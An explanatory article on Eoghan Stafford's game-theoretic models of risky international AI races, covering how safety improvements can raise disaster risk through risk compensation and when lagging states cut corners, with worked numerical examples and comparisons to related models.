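# Eoghan Stafford on the strategic dynamics of risky international AI races

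## Stafford's work and the model of two states in a race

Eoghan Stafford is a researcher who has used game theory to analyse races between states for powerful and dangerous technologies. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices made by parties whose interests partly conflict. In July 2022 Stafford was a research scholar at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit that started out within Oxford University and is now independent.

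Stafford's work on races appears in three linked working papers from 2022. The main one is *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two rival states. They find, among other things, that making a technology safer can raise the risk of disaster and that a state that is behind but capable can be dangerous. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leading state would share knowledge in return for a rival's restraint. The third paper, "Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research", has Robert Trager as first author and Stafford as one of four co-authors. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn that model into an interactive web app, lists all three papers in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

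Stafford developed these arguments with Trager and Allan Dafoe. Trager was then a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Dafoe was GovAI's founding director and has since become Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind, according to the initiative's page on him. Stafford later co-wrote "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" with 21 others, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*. The report also lists him as sole author of a response to the White House science office in which he urged evaluating advanced AI models for potential misuse by autocrats. GovAI's research scholar posts last one year, and its staff list of May 2024 does not include him.

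"Safety Not Guaranteed" is a draft. The authors presented it at the American Political Science Association's annual meeting in 2021, and a version was circulating by July 2022. The fullest version is dated November 2022. They marked it preliminary and asked readers not to cite or distribute it without permission.

### The question

The paper opens with a secret meeting of physicists at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to discuss the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air and destroy all complex life on Earth. Physicists later found flaws in his calculations, but some worry persisted until the first test, in 1945. The United States went ahead anyway, partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building its own bomb.

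Scholars had long argued that competition pushes people to take risks that fall partly on others, but had paid less attention to when that push is strong or weak. To learn what drives decisions of this kind, Stafford and colleagues look at three factors: how much each state knows compared with its rival, how steeply danger rises with power, and how much each state would mind losing.

The second factor is the safety-performance tradeoff. A more capable version of a technology is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. President Eisenhower faced such a tradeoff when he let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without first reaching him. This made a fast response more certain but, as he knew, also made an unintended nuclear war more likely. Locks that keep a warhead from detonating until someone enters a code involve the same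 tradeoff, increasing safety but somewhat reducing readiness. The authors expect AI to produce many such tradeoffs, for instance in systems that read intelligence data and advise whether an attack is coming. They use "AI weapons" to mean any use of AI by a state to gain power over others, including logistics and disinformation as well as drones.

To study these choices they build a game-theoretic model. It specifies mathematically who the players are, what they know, what they may do and when, how their choices and chance determine the outcome, and how much each player values every outcome. The modellers then work out what the players would do if they cared only about those values and expected their rivals to reason in the same way. The results describe how states would behave if they faced these choices and valued the outcomes as the model assumes. A proof makes it certain that this behaviour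 follows from the assumptions, and it can overturn an intuition that seemed too obvious to check, but it cannot establish that real governments are in the situation described. The historical cases in the paper make the assumptions plausible, but they do not test the results.

### The rules of the race

In the model, two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. To deploy the technology (the authors say "implement") is to build some form of it and use it to seek that advantage. For example, a state might mass-produce swarming drones and threaten a rival with them, or attack a rival's banks with a new cyberweapon.

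Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. The race runs in periods, and every period has the same order:

1. Each state sees its own knowledge level and its rival's.
2. Both choose at the same moment. A state may wait, or it may deploy a version of the technology at any capability level up to its own knowledge level.
3. Chance settles the result: one state wins, or one state causes a disaster that hurts both, or neither happens and the race goes on.
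4. If the race goes on, each state below level 3 has a chance α of moving up one level. The chance is the same for both states, and one state's luck does not affect the other's.

In the first step, neither state can misjudge how far its rival has got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager address such misjudgement in a later journal article, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They cite 2021 work by Stafford and colleagues for the point that a state may take too much risk if it overestimates its rival.

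Full deployment means using the most capable version that a state's knowledge allows, and it causes a disaster with probability δ0. Partial deployment means using the version one level below, which the state understands better, and it causes a disaster with the smaller probability δ1. The risk therefore depends on how close the deployed version is to the limit of the state's knowledge. A state at level 1 has no lower version to deploy, so it can only deploy fully or wait. A state at level 2 can deploy the level 1 version at risk δ1 or the level 2 version at risk δ0.

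A deployment can also fail, either because the weapon doesn't work or because the rival refuses to be intimidated by it. This happens with probability σ1 for a level 1 version and a smaller probability, σ2, for a level 2 version. The probability remaining after disaster and failure is the chance of winning. The authors call 1 − σ1 "low-tech performance", the chance that deploying the less advanced technology immediately ends the race in victory or disaster.

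Numbers make this easier to see. For some of their charts the authors set σ1 at 0.5, σ2 at 0.05 and δ1 at 0.05, and let δ0 vary. With δ0 at 0.20, a state that gets its chance to act faces these odds:

| Knowledge and choice | Wins | Disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, full deployment | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Level 2, partial deployment | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Level 2, full deployment | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

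The first two rows describe equally capable technology, but the better-informed state handles it more safely and wins in every case where it avoids a disaster. Moving from the second row to the third shows the safety-performance tradeoff, as the chance of victory rises by 30 points and the chance of disaster by 15. The authors restrict the parameters so that deploying a stronger technology always improves a state's chance of winning (σ1 + δ0 must be below 1, and σ1 − σ2 must exceed δ0 − δ1); otherwise, there would often be no tradeoff.

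When both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first. The other state's attempt counts only if the first comes to nothing. If the two versions are equally capable, each state has an even chance of going first. This rule gives the leader, the state with more knowledge, a reason to deploy other than wanting the prize. Suppose the laggard, the state with less knowledge, is about to deploy. Under the odds in the table, if the leader waits, the period carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a 30 per cent chance that the laggard wins. If the leader deploys fully, the chance of disaster rises to 21 per cent, while the laggard's chance of winning drops to 1.5 per cent. Restraint by one side alone therefore makes that period only slightly safer. The authors say that dropping the rule about who goes first should not change their results much, since a leader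 that wins also removes any danger the laggard would have posed later.

A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can neither fail nor cause a disaster. If only one state is at level 3, it deploys and wins, and if both are, each has an even chance of winning. All the danger therefore comes from what states do before anyone reaches level 3. If both waited until then, the overall disaster risk, meaning the probability that the race ends in a shared disaster, would be zero. Assuming that level 3 is completely safe is generous, because it gives every state something safe to wait for. The authors also analyse a version without this assumption.

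### What the states want

The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. (If the race never ended, each would get −q, which is worse than winning and better than losing, but this never happens in equilibrium.) The authors call e enmity. It measures how bad it is to lose, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a shared disaster). Britain would lose little if the United States were first with a new weapon, so e between them is close to 0. It is much higher between the United States and Russia.

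The model requires e to be less than 1, which affects when a state will risk deploying. In a simplified case, a state at level 1 is sure to lose unless it deploys now. Doing nothing is worth −e. Deploying is worth −δ0 − σ1e, since it brings disaster with probability δ0 and defeat with probability σ1. Deploying is therefore better when e(1 − σ1) > δ0, which with the numbers in the table means when e is above 0.4. If e were 1, the condition would become 1 − σ1 > δ0, which the restrictions on the parameters already guarantee. A state that thought defeat as bad as catastrophe would thus deploy every time it faced certain defeat, however dangerous the technology.

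When e is below 1, fear of the disaster can hold a losing state back. The authors defend this assumption by suggesting that the leaders of two rival powers might each prefer a world run by the other to one in which nuclear war had annihilated both countries. That seems right for most governments, but it leaves out a regime that expects to be destroyed if it loses. The authors call the assumption an important limit on the scope of their analysis.

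### No one in this model pays for safety

The phrase "cutting corners" suggests a government that divides a budget between safety research and faster development, and some related models work that way. For example, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) describe AI developers who may invest less in safety to invest more in performance. They relate this tradeoff to the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an AI system that shares human values instead of an equivalent one that does not.

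In "Safety Not Guaranteed", no state spends anything on safety or research, and knowledge arrives at random at the fixed rate α. A state can improve safety only by waiting until it knows more or by deploying a weaker version than its knowledge allows. The only drawback of waiting is that the rival may win, cause a disaster or reach level 3 in the meantime. "Safety Not Guaranteed" makes this simplification to keep attention on the decision to deploy. When it describes a technology as becoming safer, it therefore means that δ0 or δ1 is lower for both states from the start of the race, which neither state can choose.

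### Equilibrium, and why the authors report the safest one

To predict behaviour, the authors look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. They call the position with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1 the gap, and the position after the laggard has caught up to level 2 the tie. They write a strategy as three numbers, which are the capability levels a state deploys when it leads in the gap, when it lags in the gap, and when it is in the tie. Under the strategy (1, 0, 1), a leader deploys partially, a laggard waits, and tied states both deploy partially. Under (2, 1, 2), every state always deploys as much as it can. There are eighteen such strategies.

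They consider only equilibria in which both states follow the same strategy, never choose at random, and respond to nothing but the current knowledge levels. The last condition, called "Markov-perfect", matters most because a state that ignores the past cannot punish a broken promise, so the two rivals cannot enforce a pact. Stafford and Trager's paper on sharing technology therefore needs a different set-up.

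Even so, there is sometimes more than one equilibrium. A state may be willing to hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same, so mutual caution and mutual recklessness can both be equilibria. In their numerical calculations, the authors find the widest gap between the safest and the most dangerous equilibrium when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate. They always report the equilibrium with the lowest overall disaster risk. They concede that real rivals may fail to coordinate on it, but they want to see how the risk changes in the best case.

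Because of this choice, the authors' findings of high risk are stronger than their findings of no risk. Even states that settled on the safest equilibrium available to them would run the high risk, whereas two suspicious governments might miss the risk-free equilibrium and settle on a more dangerous one. When the authors call one race safer than another, they are comparing the best case for each.

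### What earlier models left out

Stafford and Trager classify "Racing to the precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, as a static model of a race, one with a finite and known endpoint. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI and may skimp on safety precautions to get there. A static model can show that competition leads to carelessness, but it cannot represent a laggard catching up, or a leader waiting a year because it expects to understand the technology better by then.

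Other kinds of models had some of the missing features. In repeated games, rivals interact with no fixed end, but their stocks of arms or knowledge do not grow between rounds. Stocks do grow in James Fearon's 2011 model of arms races, but chance plays no part in their growth. Economists' models of patent races include both chance discoveries and changing leads, but the firms do not choose between using a risky invention now and waiting for a safer one. In much of that work, the loss to society is wasted research spending, whereas in the two-state model it is a catastrophe that strikes both sides.

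Because the model combines chance, growing knowledge and shared danger, Stafford and colleagues can ask two questions that a static model cannot address. The first is whether the risk rises or falls when the laggard catches up. The second is how a change in δ0 affects both what a state does at each stage of the race and what happens when it acts.

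## When making a technology safer raises the risk of disaster

Suppose researchers reduce the risk that the most powerful technology available to two rival states will cause a disaster, so that δ0 falls for both. Each full deployment is then safer but also more attractive, so a state that had been waiting, or using a weaker version, may now choose the stronger one. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation. In *Notes on Risk Compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell gives the classic example, a 1975 study in which Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

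In Stafford and colleagues' model, this response can outweigh the direct benefit. The benefit grows smoothly as δ0 falls, but a state's behaviour changes in jumps because it has only a few versions to choose from.

### A race between mild rivals

Their low-enmity example starts in the gap, with enmity at 0.3. The other settings are σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05, δ1 = 0.05 and α = 0.25. As δ0 falls, the safest equilibrium changes twice:

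- When δ0 is above about 20 per cent, both states wait, and they deploy partially if the laggard catches up.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader deploys partially and the laggard waits, but both deploy fully if they are tied.
- Below about 17 per cent, both states always deploy fully.

The paper plots the overall disaster risk. The figures below are calculated from the model's rules, not taken from the paper.

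At δ0 = 0.22, while both states wait, the leader has a one in four chance each period of reaching level 3 and winning safely. The chance that only the laggard advances is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, and the chance that neither does is 0.5625, so the race reaches a tie with probability 0.1875 ÷ (1 − 0.5625), about 43 per cent. Once tied, the states run a 7.5 per cent risk of disaster each period: 5 per cent from whichever goes first, and another 2.5 per cent because the other gets its turn half the time. Over the rest of the race, this adds up to 8.7 per cent. Multiplying by the 43 per cent chance of a tie gives an overall disaster risk of 3.7 per cent.

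The same method gives a risk of disaster of 9.4 per cent at δ0 = 0.18 and 17.1 per cent at δ0 = 0.16, so making the strongest technology about a quarter less dangerous more than quadruples the risk.

The upper threshold depends on what tied states do. If both deploy partially, each expects a loss of 0.224, where a disaster counts as a loss of 1. A state that switches to full deployment goes first and faces a loss of δ0, plus about 0.014 for the rare cases when its attempt fails. Switching is therefore better once δ0 is below 0.21, which the paper rounds to about 20 per cent. The leader in the gap changes its behaviour at the same point, although partial deployment is no safer than before. A tie has become more dangerous, so the leader is less willing to wait while the laggard catches up.

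At the lower threshold, 17.1 per cent, the laggard starts to prefer a gamble to waiting. With δ0 at 0.16, a leader facing a laggard that deploys expects to lose 0.34 if it waits, 0.27 if it deploys partially and 0.18 if it deploys fully. The leader therefore deploys fully, and the overall risk at the threshold doubles from 9 to 18 per cent.

Below that point no bolder option remains, so further safety improvements reduce the risk. In this example, though, they never bring it back to 3.7 per cent. The risk is still 5.3 per cent as δ0 approaches 0.05, the lowest value the model allows here.

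These figures are for the safest equilibrium. At δ0 = 0.22 there is also a riskier equilibrium, in which the leader deploys partially and tied states deploy fully, with an overall risk of 10.0 per cent. If the rivals were already behaving that way and continued to do so, lowering δ0 to 0.18 would reduce the risk slightly, to 9.4 per cent. Part of the harm in the example therefore comes from losing a cautious equilibrium that the rivals might never have reached.

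### What Proposition 1 proves

The formal result, Proposition 1, concerns the tie. If low-tech performance is in an intermediate range and partial deployment is safe enough, the minimum risk rises steadily with δ0 up to a threshold. At the threshold the risk drops, and it stays constant from there on, because tied states no longer use the strongest version.

With the numbers above, the risk in a tie is 8.7 per cent when δ0 is above the threshold and 22.1 per cent just below it. Researchers would have to cut δ0 from 21 per cent to about 8 per cent to bring the risk back down to 8.7 per cent. A modest safety advance therefore raises the risk of disaster, and only a very large one would reduce it. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern only for the tie; for races that start in the gap, they rely on numerical calculations over a wide range of settings.

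### Safety research between bitter enemies

In the paper's high-enmity example, e is 0.6 and everything else stays the same. Tied states that deploy partially now expect a loss of 0.361, mainly because defeat hurts more, so they switch to full deployment as soon as δ0 is below about 34 per cent. The laggard starts to gamble at about 30.5 per cent, where the overall risk peaks at about 33 per cent. The peak in the low-enmity example was about 18. The same calculation gives the following overall risks:

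| δ0 | Low enmity (e = 0.3) | High enmity (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 0.32 | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.22 | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| 0.18 | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 0.16 | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 0.10 | 10.7% | 10.7% |

Making the technology safer by lowering δ0 from 0.22 to 0.18 raises the risk of disaster between mild rivals but reduces it between bitter ones. Bitter rivals already use the most dangerous version they have, so a safety improvement cannot lead them to use a more dangerous one.

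Lower enmity never increases the minimum risk in the paper's calculations. When δ0 is 0.22, halving enmity cuts the risk from 23.5 to 3.7 per cent, and when δ0 is 0.16, it changes nothing. Enmity affects the chance of a disaster only through the states' choices, and a state that minds losing less has less reason to take risks. Reconciliation can move two rivals into the range where safety research raises the risk, but the risk is still lower than before they reconciled. With low enmity and δ0 at 0.18, it is 9.4 per cent, down from 23.5 per cent.

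### When companies can adjust by degrees

The related model by Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe describes companies competing to build AI. Each company picks a point on a curve that shows the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company could keep its system's performance the same and make it safer, or use some or all of the gain to improve performance and beat its rivals. Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app for this model, imagines a breakthrough that lets every company align many AI systems cheaply, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as ever.

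This erosion stops at what the group calls the performance boundary, the level of performance beyond which further gains are prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are already there, so any safety improvement makes their systems safer. More cautious companies operate well short of the boundary and have room to take more risk, so only a very large improvement is sure to make their systems safer.

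The two models agree up to this point. In the two-state race, states that always deploy fully are at a performance boundary of their own. The models differ on how often safety research does net harm. Modeling Cooperation expects risk compensation to offset part of the benefit in most cases, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, and competition between AI companies to offset more, sometimes all of it. The group considers a net rise in risk "highly unlikely" in practice because it requires the restrictive assumptions that the improvement carries over to systems at every level of performance and that a particular mathematical formula determines who wins.

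In the two-state race, the net rise in risk comes largely from the states having so few options. At the upper threshold, tied states are indifferent between a version with a 5 per cent risk of disaster and one with a 21 per cent risk, so even a tiny safety improvement can move them from the first to the second. A company that can adjust by degrees responds to a small improvement by moving only slightly towards a riskier version, which may or may not cancel the gain. The example also makes only the strongest version safer, which pulls states towards it. Some real decisions are between two options, such as whether a weapon may fire without a human's approval. How capable an AI model to release, and how widely, is more a matter of degree, so a safety improvement there seems more likely to lose only part of its benefit.

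### Compensation without a rival

Trammell shows that safety work can backfire even without competition. In his model, outsiders first do an amount of safety work, S, and a single lab then chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys. The system avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. If catastrophe is avoided, the lab's payoff is C + k, where k measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is less than k.

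With k set at 1, one unit of safety work leads the lab to deploy nothing, and survival is certain. With two units, the lab chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival falls to 61 per cent. With four units, it chooses C = 3, and the chance falls to 47 per cent. If the lab can't build anything more capable than C = 3, further safety work raises the chance of survival, which reaches 69 per cent with eight units. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. Hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes in total, while later ones made each flight much safer.

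In Trammell's account, safety work tends to do net harm when life without the technology is better than the catastrophe and safety worries lead its users to do far less with it than they otherwise would. One reader objected that AI labs show no such restraint and may never do so. Trammell agreed that there is little of it today, but he expects more once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks. He also thinks that added risk-taking usually offsets only part of the gain in safety, partly because people take time to adjust.

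### Whether to share safety research

Stafford and colleagues point out that major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of civilian deaths or accidental escalation. Partial advances in safety might persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough while substantial risks remain. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their results until doing so would reduce the risk substantially. They add that in other cases researchers might do more good by improving a less powerful version, so that states choose it over the riskier one.

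One objection is that this could discourage life-saving work. Stafford and his coauthors reply that safety research, and sharing it, is not always harmful. Where enmity is high, states may already be willing to deploy their most powerful weapons, and making those weapons safer reduces the shared risk.

The reply is sound within the model, but a researcher would find it hard to use. In the calculations above, sharing an advance that lowers δ0 from 0.22 to 0.18 raises the risk of disaster by about 6 percentage points when enmity is low and reduces it by about 4 when enmity is high. To know which case applies, the researcher would need to estimate both how dangerous the technology is and how much each government fears defeat.

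Making the weaker version safer can also raise the overall risk. In the low-enmity example with δ0 at 0.22, the leader only slightly prefers waiting to partial deployment. Lowering δ1 from 0.05 to 0.03 leads it to deploy early, and the overall risk rises from 3.7 to 4.9 per cent. Lowering δ1 to 0.02 instead reduces the risk to 3.2 per cent. The same reduction to 0.02 helps much more when δ0 is 0.18, because tied states then give up full deployment and the risk falls from 9.4 to 3.2 per cent.

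### Does AI safety work speed up deployment?

In November 2025 Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argued that some AI safety work can raise the risk of disaster. His post, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, separates problems that company leaders and policymakers understand from those they overlook or find obscure. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a problem they understand remains open, so solving that problem brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the others. Dai concludes that work on well-understood problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making obscure problems understandable is the most useful work.

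The two-state model assumes that both governments know exactly how dangerous the technology is. In Dai's argument, by contrast, leaders deploy it because they wrongly believe that solving some of the problems has solved them all. One commenter distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something plainly good because others will react badly. Dai himself offered a counterargument, based on the views of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that work on today's models may build the knowledge needed for the harder problems later.

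Recent economic models disagree about whether danger deters anyone. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. Reducing the danger therefore does not lead players to deploy sooner, and there is no risk compensation. In the two-state race, danger does deter, because a state that holds back changes the odds of a disaster.

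Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that danger deters firms from taking risks, and they distinguish two ways a technology can become safer. In their model, two firms develop AI while a safety threshold advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Staying at the threshold carries no risk, and going beyond it exposes both firms to disaster. In the simplest version, disaster occurs beyond the threshold at a constant rate λ. If each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1 when both advance at top speed, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if λ is at least 1 − g.

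If g is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, a safe pace is possible. If λ falls to 0.4, a safe pace is no longer possible, and if the firms then race forever, disaster is certain to happen eventually. But if safety also progresses faster, raising g to 0.7, a safe pace becomes possible again, because a firm now gains less by racing instead of keeping pace with safety. Research can therefore encourage racing by making reckless development less deadly, but it encourages restraint when it lets firms safely advance faster.

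Where companies are already racing, the direct benefit of safety work should outweigh risk compensation. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines a scenario in which three racing labs run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Requiring each lab to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the risk to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on speed would lower it to 4.1 per cent. Because the 75 per cent is an assumption, the difference between the policies matters more than the exact risk figures. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), also allows for safety research that makes AI more capable. This is a separate way that safety research can hasten deployment, which the models of risk compensation above leave out.

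Direct evidence on AI is scarce. Trammell suggests that training models on human feedback may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable systems. Evidence from other fields is mixed, with strong signs of risk compensation in NASCAR racing but little or none in many other studies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of AI safety research reduces the danger.

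In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined in, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. This hints that labs are moving faster than their leaders would like. If so, they are probably close to the performance boundary, where safety work is most useful. Under an agreement to slow down, however, labs would be holding back for the sake of safety, and a reassuring research result could give them a reason to speed up.

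## When the state that is behind cuts corners

Danger also depends on how far apart the rivals are. In the two-state model, a race is sometimes most dangerous when they are level, because a small advantage could then decide it. But a laggard that catches up also learns to achieve the same performance more safely, and it no longer expects to lose, so it may take fewer risks. Stafford and colleagues compare the rivals to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cutting corners.

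### Three regions

Proposition 2 compares the overall disaster risk in the gap with the risk in the tie. The answer depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, e(1 − σ1):

- **No risk:** if e(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1, both states wait until one of them reaches level 3.
- **Tie riskier:** if e(1 − σ1) is above 2δ1 but no higher than a threshold τ, tied states deploy partially. In the gap the laggard waits, and the leader either waits or deploys partially.
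- **Gap riskier:** if e(1 − σ1) is above τ, the laggard deploys the only version it has, at the full risk δ0. Tied states still deploy partially, at the lower risk δ1.

The two quantities multiply because a deployment spares a state the harm of defeat only if it ends the race first. A higher value of one can make up for a lower value of the other, but if either is too low, the laggard waits no matter how high the other is.

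The boundary at 2δ1 comes from the choice between waiting and deploying when two states are tied and both are waiting. They are equally likely to reach level 3 first and neither can cause a disaster, so each expects a payoff of −e/2. If one of them deploys partially, just once, it causes a disaster with probability δ1. With probability σ1, nothing happens and it again expects −e/2. Otherwise it wins. Deploying is therefore worth −δ1 − σ1e/2, which is better than −e/2 only if e(1 − σ1) exceeds 2δ1.

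Stafford and colleagues prove that τ exists and lies between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1, but they give no formula for it. The proof requires a low δ1, an intermediate δ0, and research that is either slow enough or fast enough. If δ0 were too high, no state that is behind would gamble, and if it were too low, tied states would also choose the more dangerous version.

### How large the difference is

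The paper maps the regions for δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01. The map shows whether the gap or the tie is safer, but not by how much. The figures below are calculated from the model's rules, with σ1 set at 0.87. A laggard that deploys has a 2 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while for a state at level 2 that deploys partially, the chances are 12 per cent and 1 per cent. In both cases, there is an 87 per cent chance that nothing happens.

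When tied states both deploy partially, the risk of disaster in each period is 0.01 + 0.87 × 0.01, or 1.87 per cent. The tie continues only if both attempts come to nothing and neither state reaches level 3, which has a probability of 0.87² × 0.99², or about 0.742. The overall risk is therefore 0.0187 ÷ (1 − 0.742), about 7.2 per cent. The same method gives the risk in the gap:

| Enmity | Leader in the gap | Laggard in the gap | Gap risk | Tie risk |
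|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.16 | Waits | Waits | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.50 | Deploys partially | Waits | 7.21% | 7.24% |
| 0.90 | Deploys partially | Deploys fully | 43.7% | 7.2% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the tie is riskier than the gap, as Proposition 2 requires, but the difference is trivial. When a partial deployment ends the race, it ends it in disaster one time in 13, whether one state or two are attempting it. The gap is much safer than the tie only when the leader also waits.

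The risk jumps far more when enmity is high. When the laggard's deployment ends the race, the result is a disaster 11 times in 13. Averaging equally over its attempts and the leader's gives six in 13, or 46 per cent, and the small chance that someone reaches level 3 first lowers this to 43.7 per cent. If the laggard catches up before anything happens, the risk over the rest of the race falls to 7.2 per cent.

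A gamble with a 2 per cent chance of victory and an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe can make sense for a laggard that is almost certain to lose if it waits. At an enmity of 0.9, a disaster is only 0.1 worse for it than defeat, whereas victory is 0.9 better. Deploying therefore brings an expected loss of about 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.011 and an expected gain of about 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. In the calculation, the laggard starts to gamble when enmity passes about 0.86. That puts τ at about 0.11, close to δ0, as expected from the earlier rule that a state sure to lose deploys when e(1 − σ1) exceeds δ0.

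The paper's phrase "frustrated but capable" could mislead. Low-tech performance counts disasters as well as victories, so a "capable" laggard in this example hardly ever wins. The laggard does have to be desperate before it gambles. At an enmity of 0.86, defeat is 86 per cent as bad as a catastrophe that strikes both countries. Even at 0.15, the highest low-tech performance possible with these settings, the laggard gambles only if enmity exceeds about 0.74.

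### The leader's choice

The leader's behaviour also changes with enmity. When enmity is between about 0.15 and 0.18, the leader waits, although it would deploy partially in a tie. It needs only one advance to reach level 3, while the laggard needs two, so it has a good chance of winning safely. At higher enmity the leader deploys partially, because the laggard may catch up and the prospect of then losing is worse than at lower enmity.

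Once the laggard is ready to gamble, the leader may deploy fully to end the race before the laggard gets a turn. Stafford and colleagues liken this to a preventive attack, in which a state fights now because it fears what its rival will do later.

Whether pre-empting is worthwhile depends on how reliable the strongest version is. With the settings above, it fails 75 per cent of the time, so the laggard would usually still get a chance to deploy. At an enmity of 0.9, the leader expects to lose 0.57 if it waits, 0.51 if it deploys partially and 0.54 if it deploys fully, so it chooses partial deployment. If the strongest version failed 70 per cent of the time, full deployment would be slightly better for the leader, and the overall risk would rise from 43.7 to 46.5 per cent. In the examples of risk compensation, where the strongest version failed only 5 per cent of the time, the leader deployed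 fully as soon as the laggard was willing to deploy.

### How far the result extends

The conditions in Proposition 2 are sufficient but not necessary. Stafford and colleagues also prove that the tie is safer at high enmity and low-tech performance when even partial deployment is so dangerous that tied states wait. When both versions are fairly safe, states deploy fully throughout the race, and the tie can still be slightly safer. In the earlier low-enmity example with δ0 at 0.16, the risk is 16.8 per cent in the tie and 17.1 per cent in the gap. Their numerical calculations suggest that the pattern does not hold if full deployment is far more dangerous than partial deployment, or if the strongest version seldom works.

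The authors then relax three of the model's assumptions:

- **Private harm.** A disaster may hurt mainly the state that causes it. When the American military moved from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, for example, accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. A leader then has no reason to pre-empt its rival's accidents, but the fear of losing still drives both sides to take risks, and Propositions 1 and 2 still hold.
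- **No safe level.** If level 3 is as dangerous as the others, the results are largely similar. At high enmity and low-tech performance, a gap of two levels is more dangerous than a gap of one level or a tie.
- **Three racers.** A race with one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest combination.

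The gap of two levels matters because the main model has only one size of gap. Stafford and colleagues expect a laggard to become more cautious as it catches up, so rivals may show restraint before they are exactly level.

Stafford and his coauthors keep other assumptions, including that research has a fixed speed and no cost. If competing became ruinously expensive, a state might deploy just to end the race. They expect this to be rare, since most states would turn to other weapons first, and they find it hard to name a case in which research spending alone became unsustainable.

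In the model, each deployment also has the same chance of ending the race however far ahead or behind the rival is, and no state formally drops out. If a race instead ended when one side fell too far behind, the authors would expect the most corner-cutting just before that point, when a little more risk could keep a state in contention. If they are right, a policy that pushed the lagging state towards defeat would first bring it to the point where it cuts the most corners.

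### A model in which closeness is the danger

In the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that states may cut safety sharply to win when they discover they are close in capability, which seems to conflict with Proposition 2. Each state in their model has a fixed level of research capability and chooses once how much performance to give up for safety. The state with better performance is more likely to win, and only the winner deploys the technology.

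The effect is easiest to see when even the smallest lead in performance guarantees victory. Let Δ be the difference in capability and η the enmity. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard chooses 1 − η times that. With η at 0.9 and Δ at 0.45, the leader's safety level is 0.5, so it wins and has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If Δ shrinks to 0.09, the leader has to give up more safety for performance to stay ahead, so its safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

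In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, a one-shot contest, a desperate laggard does no harm unless it wins, whereas in the two-state race it can cause a disaster while still behind. Catching up in the race also brings knowledge that makes the same performance safer. In the contest, it only makes the states more evenly matched, and neither can wait to learn more. States in the contest can also give up safety gradually, while those in the race do so in jumps, which tied rivals may refuse to make.

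Emery-Xu and colleagues also analyse a version in which the loser's safety choices contribute to the overall risk. The more they contribute, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each state then bears fewer of the consequences of its own carelessness. This supports the worry about states that are behind, but it does not show that a close race is safer than one with a clear leader.

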